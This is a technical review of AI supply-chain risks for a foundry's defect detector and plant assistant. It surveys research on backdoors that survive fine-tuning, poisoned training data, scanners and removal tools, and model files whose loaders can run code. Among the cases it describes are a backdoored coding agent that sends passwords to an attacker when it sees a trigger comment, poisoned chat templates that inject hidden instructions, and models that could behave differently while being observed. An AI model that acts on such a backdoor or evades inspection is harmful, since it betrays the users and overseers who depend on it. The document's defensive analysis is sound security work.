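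Conditions in a plant tend to keep that conflict small. Integrators often freeze the early layers, which respond to edges and textures, and train only the later ones, because this takes less data and computing time. Fine-tuning cannot change the frozen layers. Plant datasets are also small, so integrators make small weight updates and stop training early to keep the detector from memorising the pictures. The trigger does not appear in the plant's pictures, so no labelled example contradicts the attacker's rule.

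Fine-tuning can leave a neuron that detects a backdoor's trigger almost unchanged. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, s − b), where s measures how strongly a pattern appears in the picture and b is a threshold. If the pattern is the trigger and s stays below b in every plant picture, the neuron's output and gradient are always 0. Only weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, still affects the neuron. With a step size of 0.001 and a decay of 0.0005, 3,000 steps would shrink its weights by about 0.15 per cent.

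In real networks, neurons that respond to a trigger usually respond to other things as well, and training on castings changes these neurons. Only experiments can show how much of the backdoor this destroys.

### The early experiments, 2017 to 2020

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the first well-known attack of this kind in *BadNets*. They trained a detector of US traffic signs to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs when a trigger, a small sticker such as a yellow square, was on the sign. The trigger worked on more than 90 per cent of stop signs, and accuracy on ordinary signs hardly changed. They then adapted a backdoored US network to Swedish signs, as a customer who had downloaded it might, by keeping the early layers and retraining only the final ones. The trigger still reduced accuracy on Swedish signs by 25 per cent on average. This was much weaker than the original attack,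 because the trigger caused errors but did not reliably produce a chosen answer.

*Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a backdoor that makes a fine-tuned model give an answer the attacker chose. The attacker trains the early layers so that any picture with the trigger produces nearly the same internal signals as a picture of the target, such as a particular person's face. The published model need not have a class for that person, because the backdoor starts to work when a customer adds the class during fine-tuning. The attack depends on the customer leaving the early layers frozen. According to the summary in *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026), the attack success rate fell from 99 per cent to 0 when the customer retrained all layers.

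*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed that a backdoor in a language model can survive fine-tuning of the whole network. The triggers were rare letter combinations such as "cf". After the model had been fine-tuned to classify texts as positive or negative, inserting a trigger made it classify close to 100 per cent of negative texts as positive. Fine-tuning does little to correct the model's response to a letter combination that hardly occurs in the customer's data, as with the silent neuron above.

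By 2020, then, a careful integrator could reasonably have hoped that retraining every layer of a vision model would clear out a backdoor.

### A vision backdoor built for full fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues' attack casts doubt on the hope that fine-tuning removes a backdoor. The attacker publishes an image network and has no access to the customer's data or training, but guesses what the customer will use the network for and collects a small set of similar pictures. The attacker uses these pictures to simulate several fine-tuning runs, looks for a trigger that works after all of them, and trains the network on both the trigger and the customer's likely task. A last round of training suppresses the backdoor until fine-tuning brings it back.

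One test took ResNet-50, a common network trained on everyday photographs, and fine-tuned all of it to sort aerial photographs into 45 classes, as a customer might. Before fine-tuning, the trigger succeeded on 0.01 per cent of pictures, so even a tester who knew the trigger would have found nothing. After fine-tuning on clean data, the network was 93 per cent accurate, and the trigger produced the attacker's answer, "parking lot", 87 per cent of the time. Four older attacks succeeded between 2 and 22 per cent of the time in the same setting.

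Training the base model on the customer's task before release seems to explain much of the difference. The backdoor then uses the same internal features as the task, so the customer's training is less likely to change them. In the experiments, released versions that had learned the task better kept more of the backdoor (a correlation of 0.54). Training on the task isn't enough by itself, though. One older attack also taught its network the task fairly well, to 68 per cent accuracy, but succeeded only 12 per cent of the time after fine-tuning.

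The attacker also has to guess what the customer's training images will look like. In another test, the attacker prepared the network with one collection of aerial photographs and the customer fine-tuned it on a different one. By a stricter measure that counts only answers the trigger changed, the attack succeeded 87 per cent of the time with ResNet-50, 49 per cent with an image network called CLIP, and 40 per cent with a third, DINOv2. But when the attacker prepared for photographed house numbers and the customer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the success rate was 0.04 per cent, although the classes were the same ten digits. An attacker who targets casting inspection could probably find some pictures of cracked castings, but it is unclear whether they would resemble the foundry's close-ups under fixed lighting closely enough for the attack to work.

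The experiment differs from the foundry's system in two more ways. Its networks classified whole images, whereas the foundry's detector also draws boxes. The trigger was a faint pattern added digitally to the pixels, so it is unclear whether a physical mark in front of the camera would have the same effect.

Some integrators leave the base model's weights unchanged and train a small *adapter*, a set of extra weights that adjusts what the network computes. This might preserve more of a backdoor, since the original weights don't change. Jin and colleagues tested LoRA, a popular adapter method, in one run on a smaller network. The customer trained 2.5 per cent of the parameters, and the attack succeeded 55 per cent of the time. One run is not enough to tell whether adapters are safer or riskier than full fine-tuning.

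### Language models, for the plant assistant

Backdoors can enter a language model before anyone publishes it, because developers train on text from the open internet. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., October 2025) reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training text. The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It is an open question whether so few documents could plant something subtler, such as a wrong torque value for one particular machine.

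Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives a developer's later training. Their models were coding agents, which write and run commands. When a file contained a certain comment, the backdoor made the agent send stored passwords to an attacker. Right after the backdoor was planted, the attack worked every time. The developer then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of solved tasks and afterward used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. The researchers also tested a refined backdoor, with extra training before release to make it stronger and to reduce its conflict with the developer's clean training.

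| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor after reinforcement learning | Refined backdoor after fine-tuning | Refined backdoor after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all the damage to the backdoor came from fine-tuning, with hardly any from reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-weight models with the ordinary and the refined backdoor both ended up solving 9 per cent of the benchmark tasks, so task performance was not a warning sign. None of the models sent the passwords in response to any of 100 inputs without the trigger.

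An attack with a 20 per cent success rate can still be effective, because the attacker can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 20 per cent chance, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. For example, a service company that wants a maintenance assistant to recommend an unnecessary part has many opportunities to try.

Measures that protect a model's existing skills can protect a backdoor too. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoored model with 1.5 billion weights that first judged the tone of sentences and then learned programming and arithmetic. When the developer retrained all the weights on the new tasks alone, attack success fell to 67 per cent and accuracy on the old task fell to 81 per cent. Mixing in some of the old, clean data restored accuracy to 88 per cent and attack success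 to 100 per cent. Freezing part of the model also kept attack success at 100 per cent.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input, rather than a word, as the trigger to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned to classify news articles, the attack still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model classified 91.55 per cent of articles correctly, against 91.68 per cent for a model with no backdoor.

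Engineers sometimes merge several fine-tuned models by combining their weights. *BadMerging* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that ordinary backdoors did not survive merging, but an attacker who planned for it could compromise the merged model by contributing a single model. An integrator who merges models from a hub therefore has to trust every contributor.

### Factory images and poisoned plant data

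No published experiment appears to follow the foundry's whole process, from a backdoor in a public detector, through fine-tuning on pictures of defects and conversion for an edge device, to a trigger placed in front of a real camera. The industrial experiments start at a later stage, when someone tampers with the plant's own training data. At the foundry, the labelling firm could do this.

The most detailed of them concerns laser welding. In *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems*, Huo, Schmies and colleagues filmed steel sheets while welding them, and pulled on some of the sheets to make the hot metal crack. They trained a small network from scratch to recognise frames with cracks, and it reached 99.3 per cent accuracy. Their trigger was a patch of light, which would not look unusual in a welding shop, but they added it to the images digitally.

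The researchers put the light into the crack frames of one video in ten and labelled those frames as normal, which poisoned about 2 per cent of all frames. The network then missed up to 94 per cent of crack frames containing the light, but was still 98.9 per cent accurate on clean frames. When the light was away from the centre of the picture, the share of missed cracks fell to between 46 and 67 per cent. The researchers also tried an attack that left all the labels correct, so that an inspector would find no errors. It could work just as well, but the main version had to alter 40 per cent of the training data.

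These figures are for single frames, but a plant would judge a whole weld. In one test video, the light delayed the first crack alarm from frame 1,532 to frame 1,654. At 778 frames a second and a welding speed of one metre a minute, the delay was 0.16 seconds, or 2.6 millimetres of weld. A line that stopped at the first alarm would still have caught this defect, but a foundry that takes one photograph of each housing would have no later frame in which to catch a defect it missed.

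*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) also reports that false labels did more damage than altered images. False labels in less than 12 per cent of the training data could make a detector seriously misjudge the size and severity of defects. Altering the images had little effect, even when the researchers poisoned more than half of the images in a class. A plant with limited time should therefore probably check a sample of its labels before looking for strange images. The study mostly concerns general damage to accuracy, which a test on trusted images would reveal, though the same test would miss a backdoor.

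Many plants have too few defective parts to train a detector, so they use anomaly detection, which learns what normal parts look like. *BadSAD* (2024) describes a backdoor attack, believed to be the first of its kind, that makes such a model accept abnormal images as normal when they contain a trigger. For vibration data, *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) covers a different attack, in which someone alters the signal while a model that has no backdoor is running. There seems to be no published test of a backdoor in a pre-trained model for vibration or process data.

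The foundry's engineer might well choose a detector from the YOLO family, which is fast enough for small devices. *AnywhereDoor* (2025) reports a backdoor that can remove, relabel or invent objects in YOLOv3 and two other detectors while they remain accurate on clean pictures. *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) reports a similar attack on a YOLOv7 detector for mushrooms, in a scenario where the owner pays an outside firm to train it. Both papers show that this type of detector can learn a backdoor, but not that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning by the next user. *BadDet+* (2026) objects that older work on detectors put the trigger in the same place on the object every time, whereas the position of a real trigger, such as a chalk mark on a casting, would vary.

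### Conversion for the edge device

The weights change again when the engineer rounds them to 8-bit integers, a step called *quantisation*. If the allowed values are 0.01 apart, 0.0149 becomes 0.01 and 0.0151 becomes 0.02, so two nearly equal weights end up a full step apart. An attacker can therefore choose weights so that the model behaves well before rounding and misbehaves afterwards.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites one demonstration of such an attack on language models and three on vision models. Scanning the original file would not help, because the backdoor isn't active until the file is converted. An integrator should therefore run the acceptance tests and any scanner on the converted file, ideally on the same type of device the plant uses.

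This attack would probably be difficult to carry out on the foundry's detector, because fine-tuning changes the weights after the upload and the uploader can't know on which side of a rounding boundary they will end up. The risk is greater for a plant assistant that the integrator downloads and compresses without fine-tuning, or if the attacker modifies the fine-tuned model, for example through a malicious package on the training machine.

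Rounding a model's weights is unlikely to remove a working backdoor. Engineers choose the rounding to keep the model accurate on its ordinary task, and there is no particular reason why this would destroy the hidden task.

### What a real attacker would need

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoor, acted as the customer and supplied the trigger. An attack success rate of 87 per cent therefore applies only when the customer has chosen the backdoored model and the trigger is in the picture. Someone who wants cracked housings to leave the foundry must also get the integrator to pick one particular base model out of millions, guess how the foundry will label its defects, and get the trigger onto the right castings. The last step needs a person in the plant or at a supplier, who might find it easier to take the housings out of the reject bin.

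Smith and Ingram, of the US research laboratory Sandia, similarly argue that academic attacks on models in general often ignore operating conditions and may fail in practice. They add that an intruder who already has access to a system can usually achieve more by attacking the software around the model.

Still, an uploader who doesn't care which plant is harmed has an easier job than one targeting this foundry. Planting a backdoor in a popular base model takes the same work whether one integrator downloads it or a thousand do, and the trigger could be something that already occurs in factories, like the patch of light on the weld. The experiments show that such an attack is plausible, but not how often anyone tries it. A lack of known cases would not show that attempts are rare, because a plant that ships a cracked housing will normally blame the detector's ordinary error rate.

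### How well scanners find backdoors

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. The programme started work in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents its results. NIST trained large sets of clean and backdoored models, gave some of them to competing teams as labelled examples, and tested the teams' scanners on models the teams had not seen.

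The teams settled on two methods. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models, when the defender has similar models for comparison. *Trigger inversion* searches for a small change that gives many different pictures the same wrong answer. If an unusually small change is enough, the scanner flags the model. Trigger inversion takes far more computing but was arguably more successful.

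TrojAI scored scanners mainly by *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect scanner scores 1. In the image-classification round of September 2022, 96 scanners from six teams averaged 0.924. For object detectors in August 2022, 70 scanners averaged 0.910. These averages include only scanners that passed a quality threshold. In the second object-detection round (February 2023), only one team passed it, with an average of 0.898. The analysts lowered the threshold to include two more teams, which averaged 0.758 and 0.722.

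The foundry's detector has several features that made scanning harder:

- It has few classes, perhaps only "crack" and "gas pore". In the 2023 round, scanners judged 73 per cent of detectors with fewer than six classes correctly, against 83 per cent of the others.
- It has to be accurate. Scanners were right about 90 per cent of the less accurate detectors in that round, but only 79 per cent of the more accurate ones.
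- A chalk mark is small. In the 2022 classification round, scanners did more than 20 per cent worse on backdoored models whose triggers were all small shapes than on those with a colour filter over the whole picture.

The object detectors in NIST's 2023 round were two convolutional designs and a transformer, none of them a YOLO model, and the images were synthetic traffic signs and aerial photographs. NIST also gave the teams 128 example models for training their backdoor scanners, and no foundry has such a set.

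Reese and colleagues also call false positives, where a scanner flags a clean model, a persistent challenge. This is partly because training without tampering can produce what they term natural trojans. If the cows in a network's training images mostly stand on grass, the network may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a scanner can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger.

A plant can't work out from a scanner's ROC-AUC alone how many false alarms to expect, and when backdoors are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose one base model in a thousand has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 90 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of clean models. Out of a thousand models, it would flag about a hundred clean ones and probably the one with the backdoor, so a flagged model would have about a 0.9 per cent chance of containing a backdoor. These rates are illustrative, but a scanner with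 an ROC-AUC above 0.9 could easily have them.

Jin and colleagues measured false alarms for a few scanners in small tests. Two older scanners, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, flagged none of ten clean models, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 25 per cent would do the same about one time in eighteen. Neural Cleanse and DECREE also missed all five models with the hidden backdoor. After fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five but identified the wrong classes as suspect. DeDe, a newer tool from 2025, checks each incoming picture instead of the model. It rejected 79 to 89 per cent of clean pictures, which is too many for use on a production line.

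ODSCAN and MIA are backdoor scanners for object detectors. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), ODSCAN fails if the attack doesn't turn one particular class into another, and MIA works only on detectors that first propose regions and then classify them. MIA cannot check YOLO detectors because they do both in a single pass.

A weakened backdoor may be harder to find than a fresh one. TrojAI's four best scanners for one set of language models had perfect scores on backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On twelve models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst were close to chance. This isn't a general rule, as the scanners' scores fell very little in another language task. But fine-tuning produces these less reliable backdoors, so an integrator may do better to scan both the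 base model and the finished one. Neither scan can rule out provably undetectable backdoors.

### How well removal works

TrojAI judged removal by a measure called *fidelity*, which multiplies the share of the attack that is gone by the share of accuracy that is left:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair cuts attack success from 90 to 9 per cent and accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent, it removes 0.9 of the attack success and keeps 0.947 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.947, or 0.85. For a clean model, fidelity is just the fraction of accuracy kept.

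Pruning, which deletes suspicious weights, scored 0.52 on traffic-sign classifiers. It also left models that had never had a backdoor with an accuracy of only 51 per cent, so acting on a false alarm would have damaged a clean model. A system that corrects the network's internal signals while it runs scored 0.97. Its developers had trained it on 288 similar networks, half of them with backdoors, and it performed worse when its reference pictures came from a different domain. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

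Jin and colleagues found that a weakened backdoor can recover when the model is trained further on clean data. They pruned a fine-tuned model until attack success fell from 87 to 20 per cent, which also reduced its accuracy from 93 to 62 per cent. An integrator would want to restore that accuracy, but the clean training that did so also raised attack success to 48 per cent. A second method, MIMIC, trains a replacement network with the help of a clean one. It reduced attack success to below 4 per cent, but later clean training raised it again, in the worst case to 47 per cent. With MARTINI, a 2026 method that reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it, the attack still succeeded 82 per cent of the time after fine-tuning.

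CLIP-Inspector, also from 2026, did work. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP networks and reduced attack success to about 2 per cent, while the networks kept an accuracy of 95 per cent. It works only on CLIP, so it could help a plant whose inspection system uses that network, but not a foundry with a YOLO detector.

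## What loading a model file can run: tests of formats, loaders and scanners

Loading some model files can run code, because the loader follows instructions in the file while it rebuilds the model. A backdoor in the weights can only change the model's answers. An attacker's instructions in the file would run with the permissions of whoever opened it, before the model processes any images, so an acceptance test comes too late to prevent this.

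### How pickle rebuilds an object

A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small virtual machine inside Python carries out in order, keeping half-built objects on a stack. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three security-sensitive operations that these instructions can perform: importing a named function or class from a Python module on the computer, calling it with arguments from the stack, and altering an existing object.

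Legitimate files need these operations too. To restore one layer of a detector, a file might have the loader import PyTorch's function for rebuilding an array, put the array's shape and data on the stack, and call the function. But pickle doesn't limit which functions a file may name. If the file names a function that runs operating-system commands, the loader will call that too. The loader can then rebuild a working detector, so the engineer may notice nothing.

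Safer formats have existed for years, but pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories (9.3 per cent), including some published by OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The foundry is quite likely to encounter such a file, because recent YOLO detectors from Ultralytics come as PyTorch files that use pickle.

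Engineers can turn on PyTorch's restricted loader with the setting weights_only. It accepts only arrays, simple values and a short list of approved functions. Many harmless models need more than that, so engineers have a reason to turn the restriction off.

### Model descriptions and operators

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes code-based formats such as pickle from data-based formats, which only describe the model. Keras, a Python library for building neural networks, has a data-based format. Its files list the model's layers and their settings in JSON, a plain text format, and the loader builds the layers from that list.

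Such a list can still be dangerous if the loader builds whatever it names. Keras also has a Lambda layer, which can hold compiled Python code. The library's "safe mode", which is on by default, blocks these layers from being loaded from a file. Digregorio and colleagues searched for ways around this and similar protections and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code. Some affected safe mode.

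Code can also run later, when the model makes a prediction. A model in TensorFlow's SavedModel format is a graph of operators. Most do arithmetic, but some can read and write files or use the network. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, tested four earlier demonstrations of how such operators can be misused, called TensorAbuse. One model sent a private file to a remote server while making a prediction, which a check that covers only loading would miss. The researchers also found a Keras layer that bypasses safe mode by loading a SavedModel from outside the file.

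The foundry's engineer exports to the ONNX format, which is safer in this respect because its graph normally contains only mathematical operators from a fixed set. A custom operator needs a separate code library, which the inspection program would have to load explicitly. An ONNX file could still exploit a bug in the software that reads it, as a picture or a PDF can.

### What safetensors closes and leaves open

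A safetensors file holds only named arrays of numbers. It has no pickle instructions, no Lambda layers with Python code and no graph of operators, so attackers cannot use any of those routes.

But the weights are useless until other code arranges them into a model. Digregorio and colleagues point out that users who receive only the weights must still trust the model's architecture, any custom layers and the code that prepares the input, all of which come from elsewhere. A repository can therefore hold a safe safetensors file next to a malicious Python or configuration file. The format also doesn't protect against backdoors.

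Converting an old pickle file to safetensors is risky because it normally requires loading the pickle file, which runs any code it contains. An integrator can do the conversion once on an isolated machine and keep only the converted file.

A GGUF file like the plant assistant's usually includes a *chat template*, which formats conversations for the model. Templates can contain conditions and loops, so a malicious one could insert hidden instructions into some conversations and leave others alone. This would change the assistant's answers without changing the model's weights. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports poisoned templates on the hub.

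A template should not be able to run code on the computer if the program using it confines it to a sandbox. In 2024 llama-cpp-python, a popular package for running GGUF models, turned out to lack that sandbox, so a template could run arbitrary Python code. The maintainers fixed this, but the safety of a file format still depends partly on the program that reads it.

### The trust_remote_code setting

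Some repositories include Python files because the standard library does not yet support the model's new design. The model's configuration file then names the Python file to use. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains that this code can run before the library reads any weights. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run it only if the user has set trust_remote_code to true. The default is false, and many companies forbid their engineers to change it.

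Several flaws published in the summer of 2026 let a repository run code even when trust_remote_code was false. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes one in transformers, the main library for language models. The library copied every field of the configuration file into its internal settings, one of which could name another hub repository containing faster code for part of the calculation. It then downloaded and ran that code without asking the user or checking trust_remote_code. Storing the weights in safetensors format did not prevent this.

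The attack worked only on computers that also had an optional package called kernels. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions in the six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of kernels. The number of exposed machines was therefore probably much smaller than 232 million, especially since automated systems download the same package repeatedly. But Pluto Security says kernels is most common on machines with graphics chips, which often hold valuable data and passwords. The integrator's training workstation could easily be one of them.

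Hugging Face released a fix on 4 March 2026, nine days after the report. The public entry in the register of software flaws appeared 81 days later, on 24 May. Until then, the only public notice was a line in the release notes that gave no severity. Nearly three months after the fix, about 23 per cent of weekly downloads were still of vulnerable versions. An integrator whose lockfile pinned a vulnerable version would have kept using it throughout that time, with little chance of knowing it was vulnerable.

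NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security found that the vulnerable code first appeared in version 4.56.0. A plant that checks versions against the database could get false alarms about those before 4.56.0.

According to a June record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), a flaw in transformers 5.2.0 let the configuration file of a LightGlue model, which matches points between two images, override the user's setting for trust_remote_code.

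### Checks in the wrong place

In July, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, which an integrator might use to make artificial pictures of rare defects. The library checked for custom code while downloading a repository, but a later step located the code in a different way and loaded it. A repository could therefore contain a file that the check missed and the later step ran.

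This separation also put people who kept local copies at risk, although keeping a pinned local copy is otherwise good practice. When an engineer loaded a model from a local folder, the library skipped the download step and the check with it, so a custom component in that folder could run without permission.

Another flaw depended on timing. The library fetched the configuration file, checked it, and then fetched the remaining files in a separate request. An attacker who changed the repository between the two requests could get unchecked code onto the user's machine. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's test, so an attacker could not realistically target one particular foundry. With a popular model, though, a few of the many downloads might fall within the gap. Pinning a revision prevents this attack because both requests then fetch the same version.

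Version 0.38.0 of diffusers moved the check to the place where the library loads the code, which is a better design because every route to running the code has to pass through it. But CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a similar mistake in some versions of transformers, which saved a repository's Python file to the computer before asking the user for permission and left it there if the user refused. The library did not run the file at that point, but a later load might pick it up from the shared cache. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, knew of no fix when it published the warning on 1 September.

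PyTorch had a comparable problem in April 2025, when a researcher disclosed that a crafted file could get past the weights_only restriction. Pluto Security describes this as arbitrary code execution. Digregorio and colleagues tried to use the flaw for four kinds of attack and managed only part of one. The flaw was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity and may have been less dangerous in practice, but the restriction still failed to do what users expected.

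These settings are still worth using. Leaving trust_remote_code off blocks the simplest attack, in which a repository openly asks to run its own code. But it doesn't prove that loading is safe, although many companies treated it as proof, according to a Pluto researcher quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). Digregorio and colleagues' 2025 survey of practitioners similarly found that reassuring names and documentation strongly influenced how safe people felt. A setting protects only the loading routes that check it, and each new feature can add another route. An engineer who also loads unfamiliar models on a machine that stores no passwords and has no internet access has some protection when the setting fails.

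### Tests of restricted loaders

Researchers have tried to make pickle safer without refusing so many harmless models. *PickleBall* (2025) examines the source code of the library that made a model, works out which functions the model's files should need, and blocks all others when the model is loaded. According to Qin and colleagues, PickleBall refused 51 of the 252 harmless models in its own evaluation, or 20 per cent. It refused 36 of the set's 51 YOLO models, but only 15 of the 201 others. A foundry with a YOLO detector would therefore probably find it much less usable than the overall rate suggests.

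In 2026, Digregorio and colleagues described RE-MOAT, a tool that opens a model in an isolated Linux container and records its *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to read a file, start another program or use the network. Loading a model normally requires only a few kinds of request, so anything unusual is suspicious. The researchers worked out the normal behaviour from 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. The method doesn't depend on the file format and can also monitor a model while it makes predictions.

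RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in one test. Twenty-seven used flaws in PyTorch or Keras, and the other four were the TensorAbuse models. The tool had no rules for particular flaws, so it may also detect attacks that nobody has seen before.

The researchers then compared six tools on PickleBall's collection, after leaving out three malicious models that worked only on Windows. They also disagreed with some of the original labels. Of the models labelled malicious, 18 only printed a message, and three others did nothing harmful when loaded. The researchers counted these 21 as harmless, which changes the results considerably:

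| Tool | Harmless models blocked or flagged, original labels | Malicious models missed, original labels | Harmless models blocked or flagged, revised labels | Malicious models missed, revised labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 6.3% | 8.8% | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| ModelTracer | 0.4% | 47.5% | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| PyTorch's weights_only | 37.8% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| PickleBall | 20.5% | 0% | 26.5% | 0% |
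| Fickling | 37.8% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| RE-MOAT | 0% | 26.2% | 0% | 0% |

"Original labels" here includes one correction, a model that the researchers found to be harmless although the collection listed it as malicious.

A foundry would probably want the scanner to flag any detector whose file runs an unexplained command, even a harmless one that only prints a message. By that standard, RE-MOAT misses about a quarter of the malicious models. The excluded Windows models also matter if the integrator's engineer works on Windows.

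The researchers also ran RE-MOAT on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. This is strong evidence that the tool raises few false alarms. It is weaker evidence about missed attacks, because nobody inspected the tens of thousands of files that the tool passed. The test also covered only loading, and left out about 12 per cent of the files because they needed additional software. Digregorio and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design a model to behave differently under observation, and their tool has no defence against this.

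### Tests of scanners

A scanner examines a model file before anybody loads it, usually by searching for suspicious functions. ModelScan mostly looks for functions known to be dangerous. Fickling treats everything outside a list of approved functions as suspicious. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses on uploaded files, combines both methods.

Qin and colleagues tested these scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models. They also tested their own scanner, DITTO, which follows the same steps as the real loader but records dangerous instructions instead of carrying them out. It then gives the relevant ones to a language model, which judges whether they make sense for rebuilding a model.

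| Scanner | Files scanned successfully | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner could process, which makes some scanners look better than they are. ModelScan missed seven malicious models, but its miss rate implies that it processed only 83 of the 92, so it failed to flag 16, or 17 per cent. PickleScan missed none of those it processed, but all three older scanners failed to process seven of the malicious files. A plant should treat a missing result as a reason to stop, since an attacker could benefit from either a failed scan or a clean one.

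Fickling's false alarm rate was 38 per cent in Digregorio and colleagues' test and 99.5 per cent in Qin and colleagues' test. The rates probably differ because Qin and colleagues used Fickling's default list, which approves only a few basic Python functions, while Digregorio and colleagues used a mode intended for machine learning. A plant that installs a scanner would therefore do well to test it on its own models before relying on published figures.

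The results for YOLO are a particular problem for the foundry. In Qin and colleagues' study of popular repositories, Hugging Face had marked 21 pickle-based files as unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 and found no attack. Most were fine-tuned YOLO detectors, which use a general Python function to look up parts of the model by name. Attackers use the same function, so all three older scanners flagged every one of these files. DITTO correctly classified a YOLO detector as harmless because it also checked what the function was looking up.

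A scanner could easily flag the foundry's own fine-tuned detector for the same reason. An engineer who sees the same warning on every YOLO file will probably learn to ignore it, and may then miss a real attack.

DITTO's results are impressive, but its developers also built the test collection, and the results depend on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models. These were mostly simple demonstrations, such as printing a message, so the misses partly reflect the same disagreement about what counts as malicious. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The language model also reads text that an attacker may have written, which could mislead it. DITTO caught the one such attempt that Qin and colleagues describe, but one case isn't enough to rule the problem out. Nobody seems to have compared DITTO and RE-MOAT on the same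 files.

The 77,974 files in the RE-MOAT study included 23 confirmed attacks. At DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent, scanning that many files would produce about 550 false alarms. An integrator that examines ten models a year could manage that rate, but a hub would need people to review the results.

Rule-based scanners also take time to catch up with new attacks. After researchers disclosed a flaw in Keras in early 2025, Hugging Face added detection rules from one scanning company. Digregorio and colleagues report that other scanners on the hub still missed examples of the attack weeks later.

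### Changing the answers without changing the weights

All these tests look for code that attacks the computer. The program around a model can also change its answers, without doing anything that looks like an attack on the computer. Write m for the program's settings and g for the code that processes the model's output. The result that the user sees is

y = g(f(x; θ), m)

A hash of the weights confirms θ, and a backdoor scanner may provide some evidence about f, but neither covers g or m. At the foundry, the inspection program could subtract 0.3 from the confidence of every crack whenever a certain value appears in the settings. The detector would still find a crack with a confidence of 0.8, but the program would report 0.5, below the threshold of 0.6, and the housing would pass.

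Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied this kind of attack on language and vision-language models in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. They left the weights untouched and changed a settings file and the *wrapper*, which is the code that prepares the prompt and formats the answer. People often download both files with a model. The attack took effect only when a hidden marker in the wrapper matched a coded value in the settings, hence the name "conjunctive". Someone who examined either file alone would see little reason for suspicion.

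The researchers tested fifteen models and mostly used harmless changes, such as adding a banner to the answer. In the five main tests, the change appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of answers. When they applied defences one at a time, including scanners for the wrapper and the settings, it still appeared in 68 to 82 per cent. The models' accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed. In judging whether a film review was positive, for instance, it fell from 91.3 to 90.8 per cent.

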